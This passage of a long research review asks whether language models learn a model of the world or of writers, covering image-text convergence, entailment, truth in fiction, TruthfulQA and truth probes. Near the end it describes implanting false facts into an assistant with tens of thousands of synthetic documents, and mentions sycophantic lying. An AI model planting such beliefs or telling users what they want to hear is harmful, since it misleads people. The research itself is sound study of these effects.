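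Short captions could explain a poor match, so the researchers had Gemini describe photos from ImageNet, a large collection sorted into categories, in up to 500 words. Agreement rose with caption length until captions reached 100 to 250 words, then levelled off. At that length, the agreement between language and image models on how to rank pairs of photos by similarity was 51% to 58% of the agreement among image models. Agreement was highest, at 0.75, when the researchers kept only the three strongest patterns in each representation, and fell to 0.55 when they kept all of them.

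They conclude that text and image models share coarse categories but not fine detail, though one of their results fits this less well. Within single categories, agreement between text and image models was 77% to 85% of the agreement among image models. For the arrangement of whole categories, it was 0.79, or 84% of the 0.94 for the least similar image models. By that measure, text and image models differ about as much between categories as within them.

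### Which items belong together, and how far apart they are

In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (September 2026), You, Jang and colleagues pointed out that the February study's local and global measures differed in more than scale. The local measure counted only which items were neighbours, while the global measures depended on exact similarities. They wanted a global measure that did not depend on exact similarities. Joining all 1,024 pictures with as little string as possible, so that one can follow the string from any picture to any other, takes 1,023 pieces. One can do the same with the captions and count how many pieces join the same two items in both.

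After the size correction, this measure also rose as models became more capable, and its correlation with the neighbour score across the 204 pairings was 0.968. This high correlation is partly expected, because the shortest network of string always joins each item to its nearest neighbour, so more than half of its pieces link nearest neighbours.

You and colleagues then made distance count. If a link has length *d*₁ in one model and *d*₂ in the other, after adjusting for overall scale, it earns a credit of

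exp(−|ln *d*₁ − ln *d*₂| / τ)

where a smaller τ is stricter. The table gives the credit for a link that is 10% longer in one model, and how much of the original agreement was left.

| τ | Credit for a 10% difference | Neighbour agreement left | String agreement left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.00007 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

Some decline is inevitable, because a stricter rule gives less credit for any difference. It is more informative that the advantage of the more capable models also shrank. You and colleagues conclude that models converge at both scales on which items are related, but much less on distances. They used the original 1,024 pairs, though, so this doesn't show that the relations would survive in a collection of millions.

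### Matching pictures to words without pairs

These tests all start with pictures whose captions are known and measure how well the models agree. Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, instead tried to find the pairs from geometry alone, as others had done for the vocabularies of two languages. For each category, such as cats or aeroplanes, they separately averaged an image model's embeddings of many photos and a language model's embeddings of several phrases. They then looked for the pairing of photo categories with word categories that made the distances between categories most similar in the two spaces.

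With ten categories, a computer can check every pairing. Most models did better than the 10% expected by chance. DINOv2, an image model trained without captions, did best, matching 80% of the categories correctly in one collection of photos and 100% in another. In one comparison of search methods, programs that always found the best fit matched every category correctly, while a faster one that settled for a fairly good fit matched 38% of them.

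Schnaus and colleagues took two collections of 100 categories each and selected the groups of categories on which the image and language models agreed best. Some groups of fewer than 40 could be matched accurately, but accuracy dropped for larger groups. Selecting the groups required the correct pairs, although the matching itself did not use them. The results therefore show that accurate matching is possible, but not how well it would work on an arbitrary list of 30 categories. The search work also grows as the fifth power of the number of categories, so doubling the list takes 32 times as long.

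In a more realistic test, they gave the program unlabelled photos from the ten categories. It sorted them into ten clusters by appearance and matched each cluster to a word. The best combination of models labelled 51.1% of the photos correctly.

Ramidi and Scharp, however, describe work by Roads and Love in which the correct pairing stood out more clearly as the number of concepts grew, probably because a larger system has fewer ties. The two findings are compatible because a list of 100 animals and household objects includes many items that differ only in details the models disagree about.

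### A shared world or a shared point of view

Ramidi and Scharp accept that embeddings of text and images share structure, but they reject the conclusion that it is the structure of reality as such. They object that people make both kinds of data. Cameras record roughly the band of light that human eyes detect, usually from human eye level, and common image formats discard details that people don't notice. The shared structure also extends to dragons, which nobody has photographed. And some of what we describe depends on us. For example, the same bowl of water can feel cold to a hand that has been warmed and hot to one that has been cooled.

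Their own explanation is that people experience certain things together, which shapes what they write and photograph. On this account, an intelligence from another planet might represent the world quite differently. They suggest testing the idea with simulated worlds whose true structure is known, and with data from other species.

This is a strong objection to the word "Platonic", but the world-model position doesn't require models to learn about fundamental reality. Cats and cars aren't fundamental either, and a network that has learned how they are related has learned something about the world. The objection is more serious when images are used as an independent check on writers, since photographers share writers' interests. Still, a photographer decides only that a fox is worth a picture, and the resemblance an image model learns between foxes and dogs comes from the animals.

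The results therefore support a modest version of the world-model position, in which text carries the broad arrangement of visible things. They don't show that text models and image models are converging on the same detailed representation. A low score also doesn't show that text models lack the detail, because a network can represent a car's angle without placing captions about similar angles close together. Huh and colleagues cite an experiment in which a language model wrote code for drawing pictures, and an image model trained only on those drawings learned decent visual representations.

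The writer-model position could explain the disagreements, since people writing about a car are more likely to name its make than the angle it is seen from. It also fits Koepke and colleagues' finding that language models from different developers ordered the captions within a category almost identically, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. But the models were all given the same captions, which would produce some agreement whatever they had learned about writers.

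The blind matching matters most for the grounding objection. Ramidi and Scharp imagine giving Bender and Koller's octopus a camera. It could embed its own photos, search for the mapping that fits them to the islanders' words, and so find out what "coconut" refers to. Bender and Koller could answer that the camera provides what they said text lacks. Their own test with unlinked photos is to say how many dogs are jumping. Current methods can sometimes work out which photos show dogs if there are only ten categories to choose from, but nobody has shown that they can recognize jumping.

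## Which world an ideal predictor of mixed texts describes

The image experiments used truthful captions, but much of what people write is less reliable. Training text includes novels, lies, mistakes and quarrels between people who contradict each other, and it is unclear from Sutskever's metaphor which world such texts are a projection of. An ideal predictor is a good test case because we can't blame its answers on a small network or poor training.

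### A disputed question

Suppose that the true answer to a yes-or-no question is "no", but many people believe otherwise. Internet forums supply 80% of the text about it, and people there answer "yes" 70% of the time. Reference works supply the other 20%, and their writers answer "yes" 5% of the time. With no context, the ideal predictor gives "yes" a probability of

0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.57

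Now suppose that the passage opens in the style of an encyclopedia, which makes a reference work 90% likely. The probability of "yes" falls to

0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.115

The world is the same in both cases, and only the predictor's estimate of the kind of document has changed. Neither number is the probability that the true answer is "yes". The answer is also evidence about the kind of document. If the next word is "yes", the probability that the document comes from a forum rises from 0.8 to 0.98, and the predictor should assign a higher probability to forum slang in the text that follows.

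If a predictor has already learned how often each kind of writer answers "yes", the true answer doesn't improve its predictions here. The true answer would help on a question the predictor had never seen answered. If it had learned only that reference works are right 95% of the time, it would have to work out the true answer to predict theirs, and doing so would lower its average loss on the answer from 1 bit to 0.29 bits.

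Knowing the truth can also help to identify the document. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) analyses a simplified case in which a hidden bit determines whether a text states true facts or random ones. Suppose each text names the capitals of two countries, and half of the texts are truthful while the rest pick each city at random from a list of ten. A predictor that ignores the hidden bit gives the correct second capital a probability of 0.5 + 0.5/10, or 0.55. But if the first capital was correct, the text is 91% likely to be truthful, and the best probability for the correct second capital is 0.92. If the first was wrong, the text is random and the best probability is 0.1. A predictor must know the first country's capital to make this inference.

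### What follows from a sentence

A predictor can learn how sentences relate to one another from text by writers who disagree about the facts. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022) prove this for entailment in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*. One sentence entails another if the second is true in every situation where the first is.

Their simplest speaker picks at random from the sentences that the speaker believes. Suppose that people can say only three things about John: that he has no cats, that he has at least one, and that he has at least two. A third of them believe he has none, a third believe he has exactly one, and a third believe he has two. Anyone who says "at least two" must be in the last group, and is equally likely to say "at least one" or "at least two" next. "At least two" is therefore followed by "at least one" in 1/12 of all pairs of sentences,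 and by itself in another 1/12. But "at least one" is followed by itself in 5/12 of all pairs and by "at least two" in only 1/12, because people who believe John has one cat never say "at least two". For speakers like these, *x* entails *y* exactly when *x* followed by *y* is as probable as *x* said twice.

Real people don't pick true sentences at random. The second proof therefore assumes speakers who follow Grice's principle and weigh how much a sentence tells the listener against the effort of saying it. Such a speaker would hardly ever say "I have two cats. I have a cat." For these speakers, *x* entails *y* exactly when

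P(*x*, then *y*) / P(*x*, then stop) = P(*y*, then *y*) / P(*y*, then stop)

In other words, adding *y* after *x* is as improbable, compared with stopping, as saying *y* twice.

A "world" in these proofs is everything one speaker believes. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen give the example "We swung our swords. That was ever so long ago." The legendary Viking hero Ragnar Loðbrók is much more likely to say this than a Reddit user reviewing a coffee maker, and each has their own world. They note that a speaker who sincerely believes a falsehood still fits the proofs' assumptions, as does a consistent liar, whose text is the same as if the liar believed it. An ideal predictor could therefore learn from both astronomers and flat-earthers that a flat Earth isn't a sphere, without learning which shape the Earth has.

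The result favours the writer-model position on what the hidden worlds are. It also partly answers the grounding objection, since it shows that text alone is enough to recover one aspect of meaning, though not what any sentence is about.

This method is far from practical. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen estimate that testing entailment by counting sentences would take about 10¹⁰ sentences, roughly GPT-3's training data, for four-word sentences and about 10¹⁷ for ten-word sentences. A language model can estimate the probability of sentences it hasn't seen, but the formula depends on texts in which somebody says the same thing twice. These are so rare that a model can misjudge their probability with almost no effect on its loss.

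Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, tested the formula on real models, from GPT-2 to Llama-2. They turned it into a score that should be near zero when the first sentence entails the second, and higher when it doesn't. On pairs of ordinary sentences, the score distinguished the two cases better than chance, but in the wrong direction, since entailing pairs tended to score higher. This reversed pattern was generally stronger in models that predicted text better. But for pairs that depended on "and" and "or", the expected direction worked better.

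Merrill, Wu and colleagues suspected that people repeat themselves more than the theory allows. In samples from books, Wikipedia, news and reviews, they found that between 0.24% and 1.88% of sentences followed logically from the five before them. Speakers who obeyed the theory would produce at most about one such sentence in 100,000. One reviewer, angry about the lemon in a beer, added "Not an orange- a lemon." Other writers gave their reasons and then stated the conclusion. If reasons make a conclusion easier to take in, an entailed sentence can be more likely than a new one, which might explain the reversal. It doesn't yet explain the exceptions, and the researchers acknowledge that errors in the models' probabilities could be responsible.

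The models' probabilities do carry information about entailment, but applying the 2022 formula to them would usually have given the opposite of the right answer. As with the green bananas, interpreting the text correctly required knowing how people decide what to write.

### What is true in a story

A novelist isn't reporting facts or trying to deceive anyone, yet some claims about a novel are true and others false. The philosopher David Lewis gave the best-known account of the difference in *Truth in fiction* (1978). He considers the worlds in which somebody tells the same story as known fact. A claim is true in the story if it holds in whichever of those worlds differ least from ours. For example, it is true in Agatha Christie's novel that Dr Sheppard murdered Roger Ackroyd, because he did so in the nearest worlds where the text is a real doctor's account.

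The comparison with our world supplies what the author leaves out. Sherlock Holmes has two nostrils, even if no story mentions them. García-Carpintero points out in *Truth in Fiction Reprised*, a survey of the debate, that in the Holmes stories it takes longer to walk from Baker Street to Waterloo than to Paddington. If we considered every world in which somebody tells the stories as fact, including very strange ones, neither claim would be true in the stories.

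Lewis also offered a second version, in which the nearest worlds are those closest to what the author's community believed. The two versions can give different answers. In Conan Doyle's "The Speckled Band", Holmes concludes that a Russell's viper climbed a bell rope to reach its victim. Futility Closet's *Truth in Fiction* (2014) quotes the zoologist Carl Gans, who observed that this snake cannot climb a rope, so either it arrived some other way or the case remains open. The first version gives roughly the same answer. Under the second, Holmes solved the case if the story's first readers thought vipers could climb ropes.

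Lewis asked what is true in a story, while a predictor has to work out what the author will write. Knowing the real London helps the predictor for most of the story, such as when Holmes takes a cab. When the snake appears, the predictor needs to know Conan Doyle's mistaken idea of vipers rather than their real anatomy. It also needs to know how authors depart from reality on purpose. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Truth in Fiction"*, argues that a dragon called Scrulch can breathe fire even if his own story doesn't establish this, because readers combine his story with other tales about dragons.

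Conan Doyle also contradicted himself by putting Watson's war wound in the shoulder in one story and the leg in another. In 1983 Lewis preferred to count each location as true in the stories, but not the claim that Watson was wounded in both, since he had only one wound. (Badura and Berto have since extended Lewis's theory with impossible worlds to handle inconsistent stories.) An ideal predictor would similarly divide its probability between "shoulder" and "leg", depending on which story the passage resembled, and give very little to "both". As in the forum example, a mixture of two consistent documents doesn't describe one world.

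García-Carpintero doubts that readers of fiction always imagine somebody reporting facts. In Julio Cortázar's "The Continuity of Parks", a man reads a novel whose plot turns out to be happening around him and leads to his murder. There is almost no plausible world in which someone could tell this story as known fact. Readers understand it by asking what Cortázar wanted them to imagine, which favours the writer-model position for fiction of this kind.

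### Whether one reality is the cheapest explanation

So far every speaker and every novel has had a separate world, but storing them all separately would be wasteful. Suppose ten communities write about the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions. Storing each community's usual answers separately takes 10,000 bits. If each community agrees with a common list of answers on a random 90% of the questions, a predictor can store the list once in 1,000 bits and each community's exceptions in about 469 bits, for a total of about 5,690 bits. It can do the same for fiction by storing London once and then only what Conan Doyle changed.

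Defenders of the world-model position can say that the common list describes reality, and measurements give them a good argument. For example, water boils at a lower temperature at high altitude, which affects physics tables, recipes for people who live in the mountains, and climbers' complaints about their tea. One relation between air pressure and boiling point accounts for all of these. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) similarly treats facts as hidden variables that have to fit together across paraphrases, translations, measurements and sources. But it assumes, without proving, that a predictor with enough data and computation will learn facts in this way.

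Agreement between strangers is also hard to explain without a shared world. If ten people independently pick one of ten towns at random as the site of an explosion, the chance that they all name the same town is one in a billion. An explosion in that town would explain the match. A single news report that all ten had read would explain it too, so agreement counts as evidence only to the extent that the writers didn't copy each other or a common source.

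Independent mistakes tend to scatter, which can help a predictor settle which explanation is right. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, starts from this argument. Suppose a text contains 1,000 sums, each with a correct answer and a wrong one. One rule generates all the correct answers. If careless pupils produced the wrong ones, a predictor has to memorise them one by one, so the correct answers take much less space to store. But if the pupils all forgot to carry, a second short rule generates every wrong answer, and the predictor can't tell from the lengths of the two rules which one is true. Krestnikov stresses that "models compress text, not reality". Compression motivated his experiments on trained networks, but he says they didn't establish it as the mechanism.

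Supporters of the writer-model position can therefore accept the saving from the common list but deny that the list describes the world, since it might just as well be received opinion. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) proposes that truthful sources, such as the BBC and the *New York Times*, are similar enough for a model to group them together. It leaves open whether these sources share truth or only surface features, such as a sober style.

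Proponents of the world-model view reply that a false system has to fit everything else people write. The sums of pupils who never carry when adding would conflict with shop receipts and bank statements, and a predictor of all these texts would need ordinary arithmetic anyway. This is a good reason to expect an ideal predictor to represent one shared reality wherever many kinds of text depend on the same facts. But the predictor would not always state those facts, since it would still write the pupils' wrong answers in their exercise books.

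The argument is weakest for errors that everyone shares. Before Copernicus, almost all European astronomers wrote that the Sun goes round the Earth, so an ideal predictor of a library from 1500 would write the same. The library might also contain observations of the planets, which fit ellipses around the Sun better than any Earth-centered arrangement of circles that astronomers then used. The predictor could use ellipses to predict the observations and still write that the Sun goes round the Earth, so its world model would be more accurate than its statements on the subject.

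Some shared errors leave no such trace. Suppose only one chronicler recorded the year of a small battle, he got it wrong, and every later historian copied him. As with the mirror-image world, the surviving text would be the same if the battle had happened in the year he wrote down. A predictor could therefore learn that chroniclers often get dates wrong, but not the correct year of this battle. When a historian's next word is the year of the battle, the best prediction is the wrong year.

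## How trained models handle false, fictional and conflicting documents

Real networks, unlike an ideal predictor, are limited in size and training, so researchers have to test how false, fictional and contradictory documents affect them. An early approach was to ask models questions that people often get wrong.

### Repeating common mistakes

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) pointed out in *TruthfulQA* that a language model can give a false answer because it has learned too little or because it has learned its training text too well. GPT-3 wrongly answered 14812 when asked for 1241 × 123, because it had not learned to multiply. It also answered that cracking your knuckles a lot may give you arthritis, a false claim that many people believe and write. Lin and colleagues called this second kind of answer an imitative falsehood, and expected such answers to become more common as models got better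 at prediction.

"TruthfulQA: Measuring How Models Mimic Human Falsehoods" tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, using 817 questions in 38 categories, one of which covers confusions between fiction and fact. When asked which rules all artificial intelligences currently follow, GPT-3 named the Three Laws of Robotics, which come from Isaac Asimov's stories. The best model avoided false statements on 58% of the questions, and a person with internet access did so on 94%. Within each family of models, the largest was generally the least truthful. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 said that you can't see anything, and the largest said that you will have seven years of bad luck. Larger models did better on ordinary trivia questions with the same sentence structure, so the wording probably didn't cause the false answers.

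Andreas's finding that a model answers more truthfully when the supposed writer is a careful professor is harder to interpret because Lin and colleagues counted "No comment" as truthful. Only 21% of the best model's answers were both true and informative, compared with 87% of the person's. Changing the prompt greatly affected truthfulness but did not significantly change the share of answers that were both true and informative. So the professor prompt seems to have made the model more cautious but not much better informed.

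Lin and colleagues tried their first questions on the largest GPT-3 and dropped those it consistently got right, which left 437. This made the test unfair to that model, but the trend with size also appeared in models not used to select the questions.

The trend describes base models from 2021 and earlier, and some systems released soon afterwards with other kinds of training did better. A high score today is hard to interpret because the questions and answers have been public since 2021, so newer models may have trained on them. An outside reviewer also disagreed with 7% of the reference answers in a sample. Lin and colleagues suspected that some of these disagreements were the reviewer's mistakes, but until someone settles which answers are right, differences between models near the top of the scale mean little.

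### Looking for truth inside the network

A model that writes a popular but wrong answer may still represent the correct one internally. One way to check is to look for a truth direction, a direction in the network's activation space that separates true statements from false ones. The obvious method is to train a probe on statements that people have labelled true or false, but the probe can then learn only what the labellers knew.

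Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, devised a method without labels. They turn each question into two statements, one answering "Yes" and the other "No". A probe reads the network's activations for both and gives each a probability of being true, *p*₊ for the "Yes" version and *p*₋ for the "No" version. Exactly one of them is true, so the two probabilities should add up to 1. The training procedure adjusts the probe to minimise

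[*p*₊ − (1 − *p*₋)]² + [min(*p*₊, *p*₋)]²

averaged over all the questions. The first term penalises inconsistent answers. The second stops the probe from giving every statement a probability of 0.5, which would be perfectly consistent but useless. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 have a loss of 0.01, and two probabilities of 0.5 have a loss of 0.25. (This loss has nothing to do with the loss in bits used for language models.)

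But truth isn't the only property that behaves this way. On the question of whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, a probe for truth would reject "Yes" and accept "No", while a probe for what most people would say might do the reverse. Both are consistent and confident, so both have a low loss, and they give identical answers on all the questions that people usually get right. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains how the method can go wrong in practice. The method first removes the most conspicuous difference between the paired statements, which is the wording of "Yes" and "No". The probe then tends to find the next most conspicuous difference, which need not be knowledge.

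*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2024) reported that even probes trained with labels on sentences without "not" couldn't classify the negated versions. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that this failure depends on the layer. It trained probes on simple factual statements at each layer of a network. From layer 4 on, they separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly. But between layers 4 and 10 they got negated statements almost exactly backwards, rating the true ones as false. In the middle layers, the probes did generalise to negated statements.

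One would expect this if the early layers recorded which words belong together. A probe for association gives a low score to "Paris is not the capital of Italy", although the sentence is true, because "Paris" and "the capital of Italy" don't belong together. By the middle layers, the network apparently accounts for the "not". Levinstein and Herrmann's objection therefore holds for some probes, but it doesn't show that networks have no truth direction.

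Developing such a direction can help a network predict text, because a text that has stated one true fact is more likely to state another. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* trained a tiny one-layer network on text of this kind. The network memorised the individual facts within a few steps. Its activations separated true statements from false ones only much later, and this lowered its loss further.

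*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tested how general truth directions are. It trained probes on definitions, empirical facts, logic, ethics and fiction, where a statement counts as true if it holds in the story. Probes trained on one kind of truth worked on most of the others, and the angle between two probes' directions almost perfectly predicted how well one would work on the other's domain (R² = 0.98). The probes failed on two kinds of lying, one of them sycophancy, where a model tells users what they want to hear. The paper concludes that networks have some directions that cover many domains and others that cover only one. If truth in a story and truth in the world share a direction, as this suggests, a researcher can't tell from a high reading on that direction which of the two the network is representing.

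Researchers don't agree on how to label fiction. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) labels statements about where fictional cities lie, or what Dothraki words mean, as neither true nor false. A probe trained on those labels would learn a different boundary from one trained to treat such statements as true within their stories.

### Two answers to the same sum

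Probes examine a network after training, when nobody knows exactly which true and false texts it has read. Krestnikov instead controlled the training text. He wrote 5,000 mathematical problems and trained small networks from scratch on a text in which each problem appeared twice, once with a correct worked solution and once with an incorrect one.

Krestnikov shows that a common way to score such an experiment, checking whether the network gives the correct solution a higher probability than the wrong one, is misleading. Suppose a mistake could take any of 12 forms, and the network gives half its probability to the correct answer and spreads the other half evenly over the mistakes. Each wrong answer then gets about 4%, so the correct one gets a higher probability even though the network has no preference for truth. He therefore calculated the correct answer's share of the combined probability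 of the correct answer and every possible mistake. A network that only copied the frequencies in its training text would score 50%.

| Parameters | Correct answer's share when the mistakes were random | When one false rule produced all the mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 48.8% |

The largest network preferred the truth to random mistakes by only nine points. The smaller networks' low scores don't show a preference for error, because small networks assign some probability to answers that never occurred in the text. No network preferred the truth to a consistent false rule. The scores just below 50% come mostly from the false solutions being slightly shorter. When Krestnikov compared solutions of equal length, the largest network scored 49.3%.

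This agrees with the argument that forgetful pupils who all make the same mistake are as easy to predict as correct ones. In another of his experiments, however, a false rule that changed only the first multiplication lost to the truth. The correct answer had a share of 55.6%, and he has no explanation for this. The networks were also trained only on sums, with no shop receipts to conflict with the false rule, so the experiment doesn't test the world-model reply that a false system has to fit everything else people write.

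### Learning which sources to trust

In ordinary text, a claim comes with signs of who is making it. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested whether a model learns more from sources that have proved reliable. They gave famous people random aliases and trained Pythia, an open language model with 2.8 billion parameters, on two kinds of short text. Definitions linked an alias to a person, as in "xyz Cleopatra", and question-answer pairs gave facts about that person, as in "What did xyz do?" and "Queen". Each definition began with one of two random strings that identified its source. Definitions from one source always matched the answers, while those from the other never did.

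In a second stage, the researchers trained the model on new definitions from both sources, without any questions, and then asked it about the new aliases. It did better on aliases the reliable source had defined, even though both sources' new definitions were all correct. The difference was small on questions like those in training and larger on questions that asked directly for the name behind an alias. The difference first became noticeable in a model with a billion parameters and grew with model size.

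The model sometimes gave more weight to the source than to the evidence. When the researchers made the reliable source wrong for 5% of the aliases and the unreliable source right for 5%, the model adopted the reliable source's errors more than the unreliable source's correct definitions. Someone who trusts an encyclopedia behaves the same way, so the result fits the writer-model position well.

It is less clear how the network does this. When the researchers probed its activations during a question, they couldn't recover which source had defined the alias, or even whether any source had. The probes succeeded when the word order was changed so that the alias came before the source's string. In the standard order, then, the source probably affected how much each definition changed the network during training, rather than being stored with the definition and checked before answering.

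Krasheninnikov and colleagues cannot fully explain the effect, and one result puzzled them. When asked directly for the names, the model did better on definitions marked with a string it had never seen than on those from the reliable source. This reversed when the two stages of training took place together. These results come from artificial data, in which trusting the right source helped the model answer questions. Natural text may teach a model less about which sources to trust.

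### Implanting a false fact

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, taught false facts to assistants that had already been trained. For each false fact, they had a language model write roughly 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook chapters, that took the fact for granted. They mixed these with an equal number of ordinary web pages and trained Llama 3.3 70B, an assistant from Meta, on the result. The 24 facts ranged from the plausible, such as Indonesia withdrawing an application to join the BRICS group of countries, to the absurd, such as gravity weakening with the cube of distance. One was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F.

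A model could learn to recite "450°F" without connecting it to anything. The researchers therefore asked it to write code for a smart oven, or to estimate a bakery's equipment maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. The model usually worked from the false version, except with the most absurd facts. It also did so in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, though all the documents were in English. It mostly stuck to the false facts when the researchers told it it had just trained on something false, and when another model argued against it over four turns.

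The model generally adopted the implanted facts after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or one to five million tokens. The web surely contains far more recipes that give the normal temperature, so the model did not adopt the claim most common across all its training text. The false documents had an advantage because they came last and all made the same claim.

Facts that the original model rated as less likely were harder to implant. The model trained on the absurd claim about gravity used the cube when solving physics problems, but it could pick out the mistake when the researchers showed it a text making the claim and asked what was wrong.

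Slocum and colleagues also applied truth probes. Ordinary probes, trained on general knowledge, usually rated the implanted fact as true and the real one as false. The same happened when the researchers skipped the training and only described the false fact convincingly in the prompt, yet these models often dropped the fact when challenged. The probe was apparently detecting what was assumed true in the text the model was processing, which is useful to know but doesn't establish what the model will maintain in every context.

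In a stricter test, the researchers looked for any direction that could expose the implanted falsehoods. They taught a smaller model 20 false facts and 20 true ones, added 20 facts it already knew, trained probes on 59 of the 60 topics and tested them on the remaining one. The probes caught most of the false facts, but missed all the false events dated after the model's original training ended and three of the five dated earlier. The successful probes may have picked up on style, because the synthetic documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages.

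### Documents that announce they are false

Many false documents in real training text have a label, such as "a novel" on a title page. Slocum and colleagues added labels to their synthetic documents and then tested the model without the labels.

| What they added | Plausible false facts | Absurd false facts |
|---|---|---|
| A sentence at the top of each document saying it is synthetic and meant to make models believe something false | Little or no change | Weaker |
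| The same sentence with a list of the points that are false | Little or no change | Weaker |
| An instruction at the top of each document to pretend that the content is true | Weaker on one demanding test | Did not take hold |
| The same instruction at the start of synthetic conversations | Did not take hold | Did not take hold |

Another label announced a fake document from "Makebelievistan", which made no more difference than the first. When the researchers asked the model whether such documents were trustworthy, it readily noticed the warning, so it could read the label but didn't use it during training. Attributing the claims to famous institutions, invented ones or nobody in particular also made no real difference, in contrast with the learned trust in Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiment.

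Next-token prediction may explain why the warnings failed. To predict a document that says cakes bake at 450°F, a network must predict "450" whether or not a warning stands at the top, so storing the false temperature lowers the loss in both cases. The warning would help the network's predictions only if it also had to predict unlabelled text that gave the true temperature, and the researchers' documents never included that contrast.

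Slocum and colleagues suggest that the instruction to pretend worked in conversations because it gave the false claims to a character, so training changed how the network plays that character and left its normal answers alone. They didn't look inside the network to check. Their explanation resembles the account by Marks and colleagues, in which training selects and refines a character. It also gives a practical test of what counts as a label, which is whether it changes who is speaking. A remark about the text wasn't enough to keep a claim separate.

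*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained a model to keep false claims separate, in a marked block, and to treat whatever the block contained as true. Training placed a block listing the false fact before each synthetic document and taught the model to predict the document from the block. This worked better than prompting the original model. But when a user pushed back over several turns, the model dropped the facts more easily than 25 comparison models that were each trained on 10,000 documents about a single fact.

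Even without special training, a model's stored knowledge can be overridden by a prompt. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) found that models almost always repeat a false answer, such as the wrong capital of a country, after a coherent paragraph that supports it. A model has to do this to predict fiction, since a novel may give a country a different capital. When sources in the prompt disagree, repetition can determine which one the model follows. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) found that repeating a claim could make a model switch away from the source it otherwise favored, and that instructions in the prompt didn't fully prevent this. The paper used made-up conflicts between equally plausible claims, so repeating an absurd claim might have less effect.

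### One picture of the world or several

A network could handle these documents by keeping one picture of the world and noting exceptions, such as "in this novel, the capital is elsewhere", or by keeping separate pictures and using whichever one suits the document. The evidence favours a largely shared picture with exceptions noted unreliably. The false baking temperature spread into code, budgets and four other languages without further training, which would be odd if the network kept separate facts for each kind of document. The Three Laws of Robotics spread beyond Asimov's stories in the same way. But some knowledge does depend on context, since the claim about gravity changed with the task and the pretend conversations did not change the model's normal answers.

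Most of this evidence comes from brief extra training on narrow topics. The original training text includes novels set in London as well as maps and news reports about the city, and a network may learn from this mix to separate a novelist's inventions from facts. The experiments with synthetic documents can't rule that out, because they supplied invented claims without factual documents about the same subjects.

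Invented subjects would allow a better test. *FictionalQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues, 2025) provides a collection of web-like documents about events that never happened, built to study how models memorise facts. Researchers could write similar documents about an invented town, with guidebooks that put its river in the south and novels, labelled as novels, that put it in the north. After training a network on both, they would add new guidebooks reporting that the town's only bridge has collapsed, and ask the network to continue a novel set there after the collapse.

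If the network has one picture with exceptions, the characters in its novels should find the bridge gone while the river stays in the north. If it has separate pictures, they should still walk across the bridge, because no novel has mentioned the collapse. Researchers could also reverse the test by having a fire occur only in a novel and seeing whether the guidebooks mention burnt houses. To check that the network stores the shared fact as one item, they could change its internal representation of the bridge and see whether the novels and the guidebooks change together. In a related set-up, *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) trains a model on contradictory biographies of the same person and follows both answers through the network as it completes a sentence about where that person studied.
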